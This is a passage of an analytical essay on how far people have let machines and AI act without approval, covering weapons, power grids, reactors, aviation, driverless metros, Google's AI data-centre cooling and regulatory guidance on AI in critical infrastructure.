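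In the F-16 case, pilots switched off systems that only warned them but came to accept one that took over the aircraft. This contradicts the simple expectation that people accept advice and resist control. The pilots seem to have cared less about a system's formal authority than about how often it interrupted them and whether it acted only after they had failed to.

### When delegation succeeded

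Delegation to machines met the least resistance when people had little time to act, the task was narrow, the target was an object rather than a person, and someone could still intervene. Missile defence meets all four conditions, and the F-16 system has no target. But three other weapons in Work's history fit this pattern less well.

| Weapon | What it did without a person | Reason for delegating | Could a person stop it? | Outcome |
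| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAPTOR, a deep-water mine | Listened for an enemy submarine and released a torpedo at it | The mine had to wait on the sea floor | No | Fielded in 1979 |
| TASM, an anti-ship missile | Searched for a ship near its estimated position and attacked it | The ship could have moved since launch | No | Fielded in the early 1980s, never used in combat, later retired |
| LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon | Searched a set area for missile launchers (62 square miles at its full range of 70 miles, more at shorter range) and attacked them | The launchers hid and moved after firing | No | Tested successfully but never fielded |

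The CAPTOR mine faced no time pressure, operators could not override it, and it attacked crewed submarines. The Navy accepted it anyway, apparently because there was almost nothing in deep water it could hit by mistake. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Pentagon leaders rejected LOCAAS even though it attacked only targets whose signatures matched those in its library. They thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have raised the cost, and the enemy could have disrupted it.

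The likelihood of a mistaken attack explains these decisions better than the time available or the presence of an override. It also explains why Patriot caused so much trouble despite nominally meeting all four conditions. Limiting a weapon to attacking objects gives people little protection when those objects include crewed aircraft. The pattern may not extend to nuclear forces, where the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a computer's false warning of attack in 1983. It also may not extend to Ukraine, where both sides have strong reasons to let drones finish an attack alone.

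These cases are also a biased sample. A weapon that enters service leaves manuals, test reports and sometimes accident inquiries, but a proposal that an officer turned down in a meeting may leave no public record. LOCAAS reached testing, so Work can describe it, and he uses it as evidence that the Pentagon is cautious. If many other ideas were rejected earlier, resistance has been more effective than it appears from the known cases.

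The record is also skewed toward fatal accidents. The Vincennes and Patriot cases are famous because people died, whereas Hawley can cite only anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991. Even for the 2003 inquiries, the Defense Science Board's full report and the Army board's findings are classified.

Nearly everyone who took part in these decisions was an officer, an engineer or an official. The public had almost no say in whether a ship's gun should have an automatic mode, and most people probably never knew that such modes existed. The lack of protest may therefore show only that few outsiders had a chance to object.

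## Automatic control in power, rail and aviation

Machines also had the authority to act in power grids, nuclear plants, airliners and metro trains long before modern AI. Opposition ranged from almost none on the electricity grid to decades of union resistance on the London Underground. Accidents in these industries have happened both when people overrode a machine that was right and when they trusted one that was wrong.

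### Keeping a grid at the right frequency

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. The grid's frequency shows whether the two match. When generation falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency drops below its normal value of 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America.

The initial speed of the fall is roughly

rate of fall = f × ΔP / 2H

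where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing share of generation, and H is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply full power from their own motion. If a 50-hertz grid with an H of 5 seconds loses 5 percent of its generation, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second. Grids in continental Europe start disconnecting customers at 49 hertz, which this one would reach in four seconds if nothing else responded. A controller could barely read the alarm in that time.

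Governors respond first, letting more steam or water into the turbines. At a typical setting, a 5 percent fall in frequency would take a generator from zero to full output, so a fall of 0.1 hertz on a 50-hertz grid (0.2 percent) adds 4 percent of its capacity. The extra power stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly low, because the governors hold the valves further open only while the turbines run slow.

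Automatic generation control then restores the frequency. A computer in each control area calculates an error every few seconds:

error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here β is the area's expected response in megawatts per hertz. Suppose β is 1,000, the frequency is 0.02 hertz low and the area is exporting 80 megawatts less than planned. The error is −80 − 20 = −100, so the computer signals power stations to produce 100 megawatts more. If a neighbouring area had lost the generation instead, this area's governors would have raised its exports to about 20 megawatts above plan. The error would be 20 − 20 = 0, so the computer would order no change and the neighbour would make the correction.

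The rules for this layer make human operators the backup to automatic control. WECC's *Standard BAL-005-0b*, the British Columbia version of a North American reliability standard, requires grid operators to run automatic generation control continuously unless it harms reliability. They must collect data and calculate the error at least every six seconds, and take over manually if the automatic system fails. The industry definition quoted in ps-wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025) also counts dispatchers' own adjustments as part of the same service.

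If the frequency keeps falling, relays in substations disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. Engineers choose the blocks and trigger frequencies in advance, but the relays then act without human approval. In August 2019, relays in Britain cut off about a million customers after a lightning strike and the loss of two large power stations. The inquiries focused on why the power stations had failed and why the disturbance had stranded trains. Hardly anyone seems to have argued that a person should have approved the disconnections.

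Frequency control probably met so little resistance because people could never have done most of it by hand. Substation relays took no work from controllers, and they caused small blackouts only to prevent large ones. Most customers have never heard of these relays, however, so their lack of objection is only weak evidence that they would agree to them.

### Reactor protection and Three Mile Island

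A reactor protection system has the simpler task of stopping the nuclear reaction when a measurement passes a limit. Many plants have four separate sets of sensors, called channels, for quantities such as coolant pressure and the intensity of the reaction. If measurements in two of the four channels pass the limit, the system cuts the current to the devices that hold up the control rods. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the rods then fall into the core under their own weight within a few seconds. The reactor also shuts down if the protection system loses power, because the rods are no longer held up.

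Requiring two of the four channels to agree before a shutdown guards against both false alarms and missed emergencies. If each channel has a 1 percent chance of each error and the channels fail independently, the chance of a false shutdown is about 6 × 0.01², or 0.06 percent, because any of six pairs of channels could raise a false alarm together. The system misses a real emergency only if at least three channels fail to detect it, which has a chance of about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million. These figures are far too optimistic if the channels share a flaw, such as the same mistake in their software.

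Operators can start a shutdown themselves but cannot veto an automatic one, which puts the system at about level 7 on the ten-step scale. They have little reason to object, because an unnecessary shutdown costs the company some electricity sales, while a missed one could destroy the plant.

A nuclear reactor still produces heat after the reaction stops, at first about 6 or 7 percent of its full power, so it needs cooling for days. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut the flow of the automatic emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve open.

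The operators' reasons made sense given what they could see. The NRC explains that they had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so they used a tank called the pressuriser as a gauge, and they wanted to keep it from filling completely. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to pick out the important ones.

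The accident is a strong argument for automatic control, since operators wrongly overrode a system that had responded correctly. But it is just as much a case of bad advice, because the instruments misled the people who had to decide. Designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which develop too fast for anyone to manage by hand, and had left smaller leaks largely to operators without giving them suitable displays or training. After the accident, operators could still turn the pumps down, but the NRC tightened the rule, telling them to keep the pumps running until the coolant was well below boiling point.

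### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread to parts of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the early stages to a control room at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The control room's alarm software froze shortly after 14:14, and the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was operating normally. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected.

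Other companies phoned with warnings that conflicted with what the operators believed, and one operator dismissed a report from a neighbouring utility as wrong or irrelevant. FirstEnergy's computer staff had received automatic messages that two servers had failed. They restarted one and thought they had fixed the problem, but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry's reliability council, says more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm system.

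An alarm only informs people, so this was a failure of advisory automation. The server failures also stopped FirstEnergy's automatic generation control twice, for about 15 minutes each time, but the Task Force found that this did not appear to affect the blackout. Losing the alarms did much more harm than losing automatic control, because the operators were relying on the alarms without knowing that they had stopped.

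Automatic control then made matters worse. At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected a major line that had no short circuit. Relays of this type divide a line's voltage by its current. A short circuit gives a low result because it lowers the voltage and raises the current, but a badly overloaded line can also give a low result, as this one did. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force wrote that the relay "operated as it was designed to do". Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The investigators concluded that nobody can stop such a cascade once it begins, and that similar relays had sped it up and left operators less time to contain it.

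Yet automatic load shedding also helped to keep most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces supplied. North-east Ohio had no relays to disconnect customers when the voltage fell, and the investigators' modelling indicated that such relays might have prevented the overloads that spread the blackout. More automation would have helped in one place and less sensitive automation in another, so the accident doesn't support a general preference for either people or machines.

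Most of the automatic defences worked as intended in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, but Spain and Portugal still lost power. High voltage caused the blackout, the first time it had done so in Europe. The blackout developed quickly, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators. Grid operators had just stopped two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the network, but the measures they used also raised the voltage.

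| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current links to France and Morocco have disconnected |

Many of the power plants had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that affects voltage without delivering energy. Each time a plant disconnected, the grid lost some of that absorption, the voltage rose further, and protection equipment disconnected more plants. The grid lost step with Europe 22 seconds after the loss in Granada.

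Load shedding started on time in both countries, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, and could not correct high voltage. Modern Power Systems reports that the Spanish government's inquiry raised the possibility that load shedding made the problem worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), likewise said that its defence systems had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind.

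The Government of Spain (2025) found that some power plants had disconnected improperly, and that others assigned to control the voltage had not done so as the rules required. It also found that Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, had not replaced a plant that dropped out of the voltage-control plan the evening before. Red Eléctrica therefore had an interest in stressing that its own automatic systems had worked.

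Human operators were also too slow. They can lower the voltage by connecting large coils called shunt reactors, but in Spain they did this by hand. According to ENTSO-E, about 58 percent of the coils' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The expert panel recommended controlling the coils automatically, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The panel also recommended that grid operators check the settings of protection equipment and redesign their defence plans for rapid changes in voltage. Its 49 members came from grid operators and regulators, who already depend on automatic control, so their advice is weak evidence of what the public would accept, but it does show that these specialists responded to a failure of automatic protection by asking for more automation.

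### Überlingen and the 737 MAX

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft, estimates when they will be closest, and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision could be about half a minute away. If both aircraft have the system, their units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens while part of his warning system was off for maintenance, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance system on the planes, TCAS, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Tupolev's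 pilots followed the controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

German investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had acted against the way TCAS was supposed to work, and that international rules on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in 2001 because of a similar conflict of instructions. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow the system even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

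TCAS formally gives only advice, because it recommends one manoeuvre and leaves the pilots to fly it. That would put it at level 4, but the rule removes most of their choice. This restriction is justified because each crew's manoeuvre is safe only if the other crew follows its own instruction. A pilot who exercises independent judgment puts the people in the other aircraft at risk, so the usual argument for a human veto counts against one here. Airbus has since offered an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre itself, though pilots can disconnect it.

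Most pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX did not know that it had an automatic system called MCAS. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by adjusting the tail to push the nose down. It acted on a reading from one sensor, could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in under ten seconds, and could start again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. Boeing asked the FAA, the American aviation regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived FAA officials about the system.

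A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots lost control of both aircraft, and 346 people died. Boeing's secrecy about MCAS explains the first crash better than the second, because by March 2019 the company had told airlines about the system and how to switch it off. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail enough by hand.

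Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and it did not carry passengers again in the United States until December 2020. It still had MCAS when it returned, but the new version compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can always be overcome by a pilot pulling back on the control column. Pilots also learn about it in a simulator. Regulators had objected to the system's excessive authority, its reliance on a single sensor and the lack of training, but not to automatic control of the tail itself. The F-16 system that pilots came to trust also takes the controls in an emergency, but pilots knew about it and could override it.

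### Driverless trains in Paris and London

Railways show most clearly how much resistance depends on jobs, because people in different places have reacted differently to the same technology. At grade 2 on the industry's scale of automation, the train drives and brakes by itself between stations, while a driver in the cab typically closes the doors, starts the train and handles emergencies. At grade 4, the train runs without staff aboard.

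New metro lines have opened fully automated with little trouble. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, Paris opened Line 14 in 1998, and Copenhagen followed in 2002. A new line has no drivers to displace, and its builders can include platform-edge barriers from the start to keep people off the track.

Converting an existing line is harder. Paris Line 1 opened in 1900 and was one of the busiest in the city when its operator, RATP, decided to remove the drivers. RATP negotiated with the unions for years, promised that nobody would lose their job, and moved drivers to other lines or posts. It installed platform doors while the line stayed open, and ran driverless trains alongside conventional ones from late 2011 until the conversion finished about a year later. RATP converted Line 4 about a decade later.

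The agreement in Paris supports the idea that job guarantees soften opposition based on fear of redundancy. But drivers who accept automation may keep their jobs and still lose much of their bargaining power, which was the unions' other concern. During the long strike over French pensions in the winter of 2019–20, the driverless Lines 1 and 14 ran normally while most of the metro was closed or severely reduced.

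London has had automatic driving since the Victoria line opened in 1968, and several other Underground lines now use it. Passengers and unions are used to machines controlling a train's speed and brakes, but a driver has stayed in the cab. The two main unions for train drivers, ASLEF and the RMT, have repeatedly threatened to strike over proposals to remove the driver. They argue that passengers need someone trained to evacuate a train in a narrow tunnel, and that old stations and tunnels make driverless operation unsafe.

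The unions are defending their members' jobs, but the safety argument is also sound, because many of London's deep tunnels have no walkway beside the track and most of its older stations have no platform doors. Conversion would also cost billions of pounds, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay is due to the unions. Even so, the London case separates objections to automatic driving from objections to removing the driver, which surveys tend to combine. The people resisting the driver's removal have accepted automatic driving.

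### What the accepted systems had in common

Most of the automation people accepted in these industries followed fixed rules, had limits that engineers could test, could fall back to a safe state, and had a regulator's approval. Some systems lacked one of these features, and others had most of them and still failed.

| System | Rule | Safe state | Opposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load shedding | Disconnects chosen customers at a set frequency | A smaller blackout | Almost none |
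| Reactor protection | Drops the control rods when two channels pass a limit | Shut down, provided cooling continues | Little |
| TCAS | Tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close | None, because the aircraft must keep flying | Conflicting rules until 2003 |
| Original MCAS | Pushed the nose down when one sensor gave a high reading | None | Worldwide grounding after two crashes |
| Driverless metro | Obeys signals, speed limits and door checks | A stopped train | Mainly from unions, where drivers already had the work |

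The four features do not guarantee safety, as MCAS shows. It followed a fixed rule and had the FAA's approval, but Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond to a fault faster than the crews did. The relay that started the 2003 cascade also followed its rule exactly. The features better explain why institutions accept automation than show that it will work. They let engineers say in advance what a machine will do and investigators check afterwards whether it did so. Correcting a fault then means changing a setting or a rule, as regulators did with MCAS.

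A learned model lacks the first two features in their usual form. Its developers can stop it from changing, but they still can't read off a rule for when it will open a circuit breaker. Testing is also harder. Engineers can test a relay across the full range of voltage and current it measures. A model that uses 300 measurements could face about 10⁹⁰ combinations even if each measurement could only be high or low. Mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing. In 2017, researchers proved several safety properties of neural networks for collision avoidance in drones, but each network had only five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. Extra copies of a model would add less protection than extra channels in a reactor, since identical copies would make the same mistakes.

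The safe state depends more on the plant than on the controller. A learned model could run a train or a reactor's cooling pumps within limits enforced by a conventional protection system, which would stop the train or shut down the reactor if the model went wrong. A regulator could approve this arrangement without fully understanding the model, so this may be the easiest way for AI to gain control of physical equipment. Each retrained version might need new approval.

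This approach works less well for a whole grid, which has no safe state comparable to a stopped train. In Spain, protection equipment disconnected one power plant after another to keep each plant safe, and together the disconnections brought down the network. Fixed limits also protect only against dangers that someone has thought to measure. A learned controller might detect an unfamiliar danger sooner than a relay that measures only frequency, but it might also create one, and a control-room operator would have only seconds to tell which had happened.

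## AI in the operation of critical infrastructure

Power companies, railways and airlines accepted much automatic control when it followed fixed rules. They have used machine-learning models mostly for advice. A few of these models do control equipment, and in the best-documented case the operators themselves asked for the switch from advice to control.

### What utilities use AI for

Electricity companies already use deep learning to forecast demand and the weather, manage trees near power lines and coordinate small energy sources such as home batteries, according to *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of articles from the trade publication Utility Dive. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that they also use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first.

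An AI that only gives advice can still have a large effect on a power grid through its forecasts. Suppose a grid needs 20,000 megawatts tomorrow evening and the forecast is 2 percent too low. The grid will be short by 400 megawatts, about the output of a mid-sized gas-fired power station. Because a cold station may take hours to start, a controller who trusted the forecast would have to use reserves or buy power at short notice.

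A forecast can change how equipment runs without anyone approving the change, even though it is formally only an input to a decision. In Texas, dispatch software recalculates about every five minutes how much each power station should produce and sends out the instructions automatically. The software is a conventional optimiser that relies on forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. If a learned model supplies one of those forecasts, its errors can change a turbine's output before a person has looked at them. Utilities have used neural networks to forecast demand since the 1990s, apparently with little public controversy. People may have accepted learned models having some influence over automatic control without thinking of it as delegation.

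Interconnection studies are much slower. Before a new power station or data centre connects to the grid, engineers simulate whether the network could still cope if a line or transformer failed. A network with 10,000 of these components has 10,000 single failures to check, but about 50 million possible pairs of failures. A learned model can estimate which combinations look dangerous, so engineers run the full simulation only on those. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning.

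This is advice, but it has the same weakness as a shortlist of targets, because engineers may never examine a dangerous combination that the model ranked as safe. However, they have months to test the model against full simulations, and a mistake in a study does not immediately cut off anyone's power.

Operators have less time to check advice they receive in the control room. The US Department of Energy is paying for some of this work through the Genesis Mission, its programme for applying AI to science and energy. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the money is for AI that helps operators as events unfold, speeds up interconnection studies and manages grid operations. Helping operators is advisory, but a tool that manages the grid could either advise operators or control the grid itself. Funding also comes well before routine use.

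Researchers have tested learned models as controllers of simulated power grids. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which software agents keep a simulated network running by switching lines and redirecting power. In a 2021 round, the organisers also scored agents on whether they warned a human operator before running into trouble. An agent that does this well would let the operator concentrate on the difficult moments. Success in simulation doesn't show that it could recognise those moments on a real network, where sensors fail and storms bring down several lines at once.

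Wilden reports that uneven and unauditable results are holding back wider use of AI at utilities. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is a problem for advice as well as control. If a model ranks a transformer low for maintenance and the transformer then catches fire, the utility will have to explain the ranking to its regulator, even though a manager approved it.

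### Google's data-centre cooling

Google went from using AI to advise on data centre cooling to letting it control the cooling within about two years. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended more efficient settings for this equipment, and operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. By August 2018, AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*).

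The operators prompted the change by asking the developers whether they could get similar savings without carrying out the recommendations by hand. They said the recommendations had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but took too much effort and supervision to implement. The F-16 pilots who switched off collision warnings but came to accept automatic recovery had a similar complaint. In both cases, the advice required more of people's attention than the automatic action did.

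Every five minutes, the control system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination that should use the least energy while meeting safety constraints. An operator who had to approve every choice would have to review 288 a day.

The developers used eight safety mechanisms. In one, the AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. Another checks each chosen action twice, first against the operators' limits and then, after it reaches the data centre, against the local control system's limits. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and the system then returns to conventional rules. On the ten-step scale, the system moved from about level 4 to about level 7, but it still operated within limits that people had set.

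Gasparik and colleagues write that they confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Even with these limits, the efficiency gain rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent over nine months. They measured efficiency as the electricity needed for each ton of cooling, a standard unit of heat removal. A plant that used 0.60 kilowatts per ton before would use about 0.53 after a 12 percent improvement and 0.42 after a 30 percent one. If cooling took a tenth of a site's electricity, the larger improvement would cut the site's total electricity use by about 3 percent.

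These figures don't show that control saves more energy than advice, because Gasparik and colleagues compared performance with a historical baseline from before AI control rather than running the advisory and automatic versions side by side. DeepMind announced in 2016 that the advisory system could cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent, a larger figure from a different test. The clearest benefit of delegation was that it saved the operators work.

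The account comes from the company that built and used the system, and it doesn't include how often operators took back control. It is still good evidence that people who had worked with an AI adviser could want it to act. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was impressed when the AI learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. He had not expected this, and unexpected behaviour makes learned controllers hard to approve. It was welcome here because the AI could act only within limits that people had chosen.

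Google also had an easier decision than a public utility would. It owned the building, employed the operators, would have borne much of the cost if servers overheated, and had a working conventional controller to fall back on. A water company that gave AI control of its treatment works would be taking a risk on behalf of customers who can't choose another supplier.

### Other learned controllers

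Google also tested AI control inside the server rooms. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning system that regulated temperature and airflow on a server floor after just a few hours. The system built a model of the room from data and used it to choose its actions. Because the test used real equipment, it is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't establish reliability over years.

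DeepMind later worked with the cooling company Trane on live experiments at two other facilities. The energy savings reported in 2022 were about 9 and 13 percent, much smaller than Google's 30 percent. A controller that works well in one building may save less energy in another with fewer sensors or less flexible equipment.

In early 2022, an AI system from the automation company Yokogawa ran part of a distillation process at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days without a break. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not handle the process well enough. After this trial, the plant's owner formally adopted the system for routine use in 2023. Yokogawa sells the technology, so its claims about savings deserve some caution, but the owner's decision to keep using the system is better evidence that it works than a press release about a pilot.

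In electricity, the clearest examples involve batteries. Tesla's Autobidder software uses machine learning, among other methods, to offer a battery's power to the market and control when it charges and discharges. The Hornsdale battery in South Australia has used it. The software trades without a person approving each trade, but it controls one asset that trades within market rules, and the grid operator remains responsible for the whole network. Giving an AI authority to reconfigure a national grid would be a much larger step.

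Mobile phone networks automatically switch off spare radio capacity when traffic is low and restore it as demand returns. Equipment makers now sell versions of this function that use machine learning. A mistake may slow downloads for a few minutes, but it could be far more serious if it blocked an emergency call. Other companies advertise AI that adjusts pumps at waterworks or air blowers at sewage plants. Sellers' figures for energy savings are weak evidence that operators have handed control to AI, unless the sellers also report whether the software changed the settings itself and for how long.

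In all these deployments, the AI has a narrow task and the equipment can usually return to conventional or manual control. Energy savings are easy to measure, so the owner soon knows whether the AI is helping. It is harder to test whether an AI can prevent rare blackouts, because a bad controller might run for years before the conditions that reveal its flaws occur.

### Rules for plants, products and reactors

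Security agencies from seven countries have published the most direct advice on the subject, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued this voluntary guidance jointly with eight partners, including the US National Security Agency and Australian, British and German agencies.

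The agencies treat AI that controls equipment more strictly than AI that gives advice. For "passive" AI, which makes recommendations, they suggest using the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For "active" AI, which influences control directly, they urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise owners to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop. If AI is rewriting the control logic, they want safety thresholds, independent sensors or other points at which a person can step in.

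The agencies also recommend that a plant send data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the plant's network. This would limit most AI to giving advice, whatever its owner intended. The AI could warn that a pump is about to fail, but it would have no connection through which to stop the pump. The agencies prefer this arrangement partly because an attacker who took over the AI could not use it to get into the plant. A utility that followed their advice might therefore keep a person between the AI and the machinery for security reasons, even if it trusted the AI's decisions completely.

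AI that only gives advice also has to meet demanding standards. In a hypothetical example, the agencies describe AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It can only read the plant's data, but they would still have the owner log its inputs and outputs, watch for abnormal predictions and make sure false alarms are rare. They warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They are firmest about large language models, which they think "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Part of their reason is that a model can invent plausible information and mislead the people making a decision, which can happen even when the model has no authority.

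The European Union's binding AI Act (2024) sorts systems mainly by risk. AI is generally high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's examples include systems that monitor water pressure, which might be high-risk even if they only sound an alarm and leave the response to a person. An AI that adjusts cooling to save electricity acts directly, but it might not be high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone.

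A system's authority does matter in two other parts of the Act. Some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt if they do not materially influence a decision, for example because they only do preparatory work. Advisory software can qualify, but software whose recommendations everyone follows should not, even if a person takes the final action. For systems that remain high-risk, human oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. The people overseeing them must be able to disregard the output or stop the system, and developers must help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act therefore treats control somewhat more strictly than advice, but does not prohibit AI from controlling infrastructure.

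The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the infrastructure uses on its high-risk list, and from a year later to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The delay affects both advisory and controlling systems, so it is weak evidence of how Europeans view delegation.

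The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out what it called notional levels of AI autonomy in its 2023 AI strategic plan. The levels are a planning aid rather than a licensing rule.

| NRC level | Who makes the decision | What the AI does | Rough place on the ten-step scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | People | Nothing | 1 |
| 1, insight | People | Gives guidance that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control | 2 to 4 |
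| 2, collaboration | People | Makes recommendations that could affect them, which a person checks and carries out | 2 to 4 |
| 3, operation | The machine, with human oversight | Makes and carries out decisions that could affect them | 6 or 7 |
| 4, fully autonomous | The machine | Operates and adapts without relying on people | 8 to 10 |

The NRC expected higher levels to need more regulatory scrutiny, so its approach is stricter on AI that controls than on AI that advises. But levels 1 and 2 are both advisory and differ in what is at stake. A program that searches maintenance documents, such as the one California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant began using in 2024, is at level 1. A program that recommends a change to the reactor's cooling would be at level 2, though the operator has the same authority in both cases. In 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a paper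 that considered autonomy and the consequences of failure together. This is sensible because a fully automatic system with a trivial job may need less scrutiny than an advisory system whose mistake could damage the core.

### New York's inquiry and the cost of turning back

New York's regulators didn't know what AI utilities were using, so on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their policies for it. The order opened an inquiry and contained no findings about the companies' conduct, although some headlines called it an audit. The utilities will have to report twice a year and say whether each system uses generative AI or older machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

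The order covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so a forecasting tool and an automatic controller both belong on the list. The regulators raised concerns about invented answers, bias, poor transparency, privacy, cyberattacks and systems that break down in unfamiliar conditions, which also apply to both. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, acknowledged that some AI had already benefited New Yorkers.

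Companies and regulators described mostly advisory uses. Utility Dive reports that Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation, and National Grid has used a system called GridCARE to help free up capacity for large new customers. However, these are examples that companies were willing to discuss, and a full inventory could include automatic functions that suppliers built into devices without drawing attention to them. CISA and its partners advise owners to require suppliers to disclose such functions in their contracts.

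In *Load-Bearing*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are more worried about where this is leading. They argue that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone is building safeguards. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet and began a struggle with cyber threats that continues today. They want companies and governments to act now, before changes become too difficult and expensive.

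A company can come to depend on AI that only gives advice, without anyone choosing that dependence. Suppose a utility buys a forecasting model and keeps its six human forecasters to check it. Over the next five years, four retire, and the company doesn't replace them because the model is usually right. Then the last two leave, and nobody remembers how to make a forecast without the model. The company never gave the model authority over the grid, but it would now have to hire and train people before it could switch the model off. Google could become similarly dependent on AI in its cooling system if engineers stopped maintaining the conventional rules that take over when operators leave AI control.

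Keeping AI advisory therefore does not by itself keep a decision reversible. A company would also need staff who practise working without the AI and a conventional system that it tests regularly. Both cost money and seem wasteful while the AI is working well.

Pendleton and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that AI is already becoming essential to running the grid, if that means controlling it. The uses that New York's utilities have described don't support a claim that strong, though a grid can come to depend on forecasts. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) also warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving security monitoring. He runs Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, but attackers really are interested in industrial systems.

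### Dislike of delegation or ordinary engineering

When a new device can move equipment, engineers test it away from the plant, run it beside the old system, limit what it can do and keep a way to switch it off. CISA and its partners recommend much the same for AI, and tell owners to test its effects on safety as they would for any other new operational technology. They also suggest first asking whether an established tool would do the job. The advice looks like ordinary engineering practice, and most of it would apply to a conventional controller.

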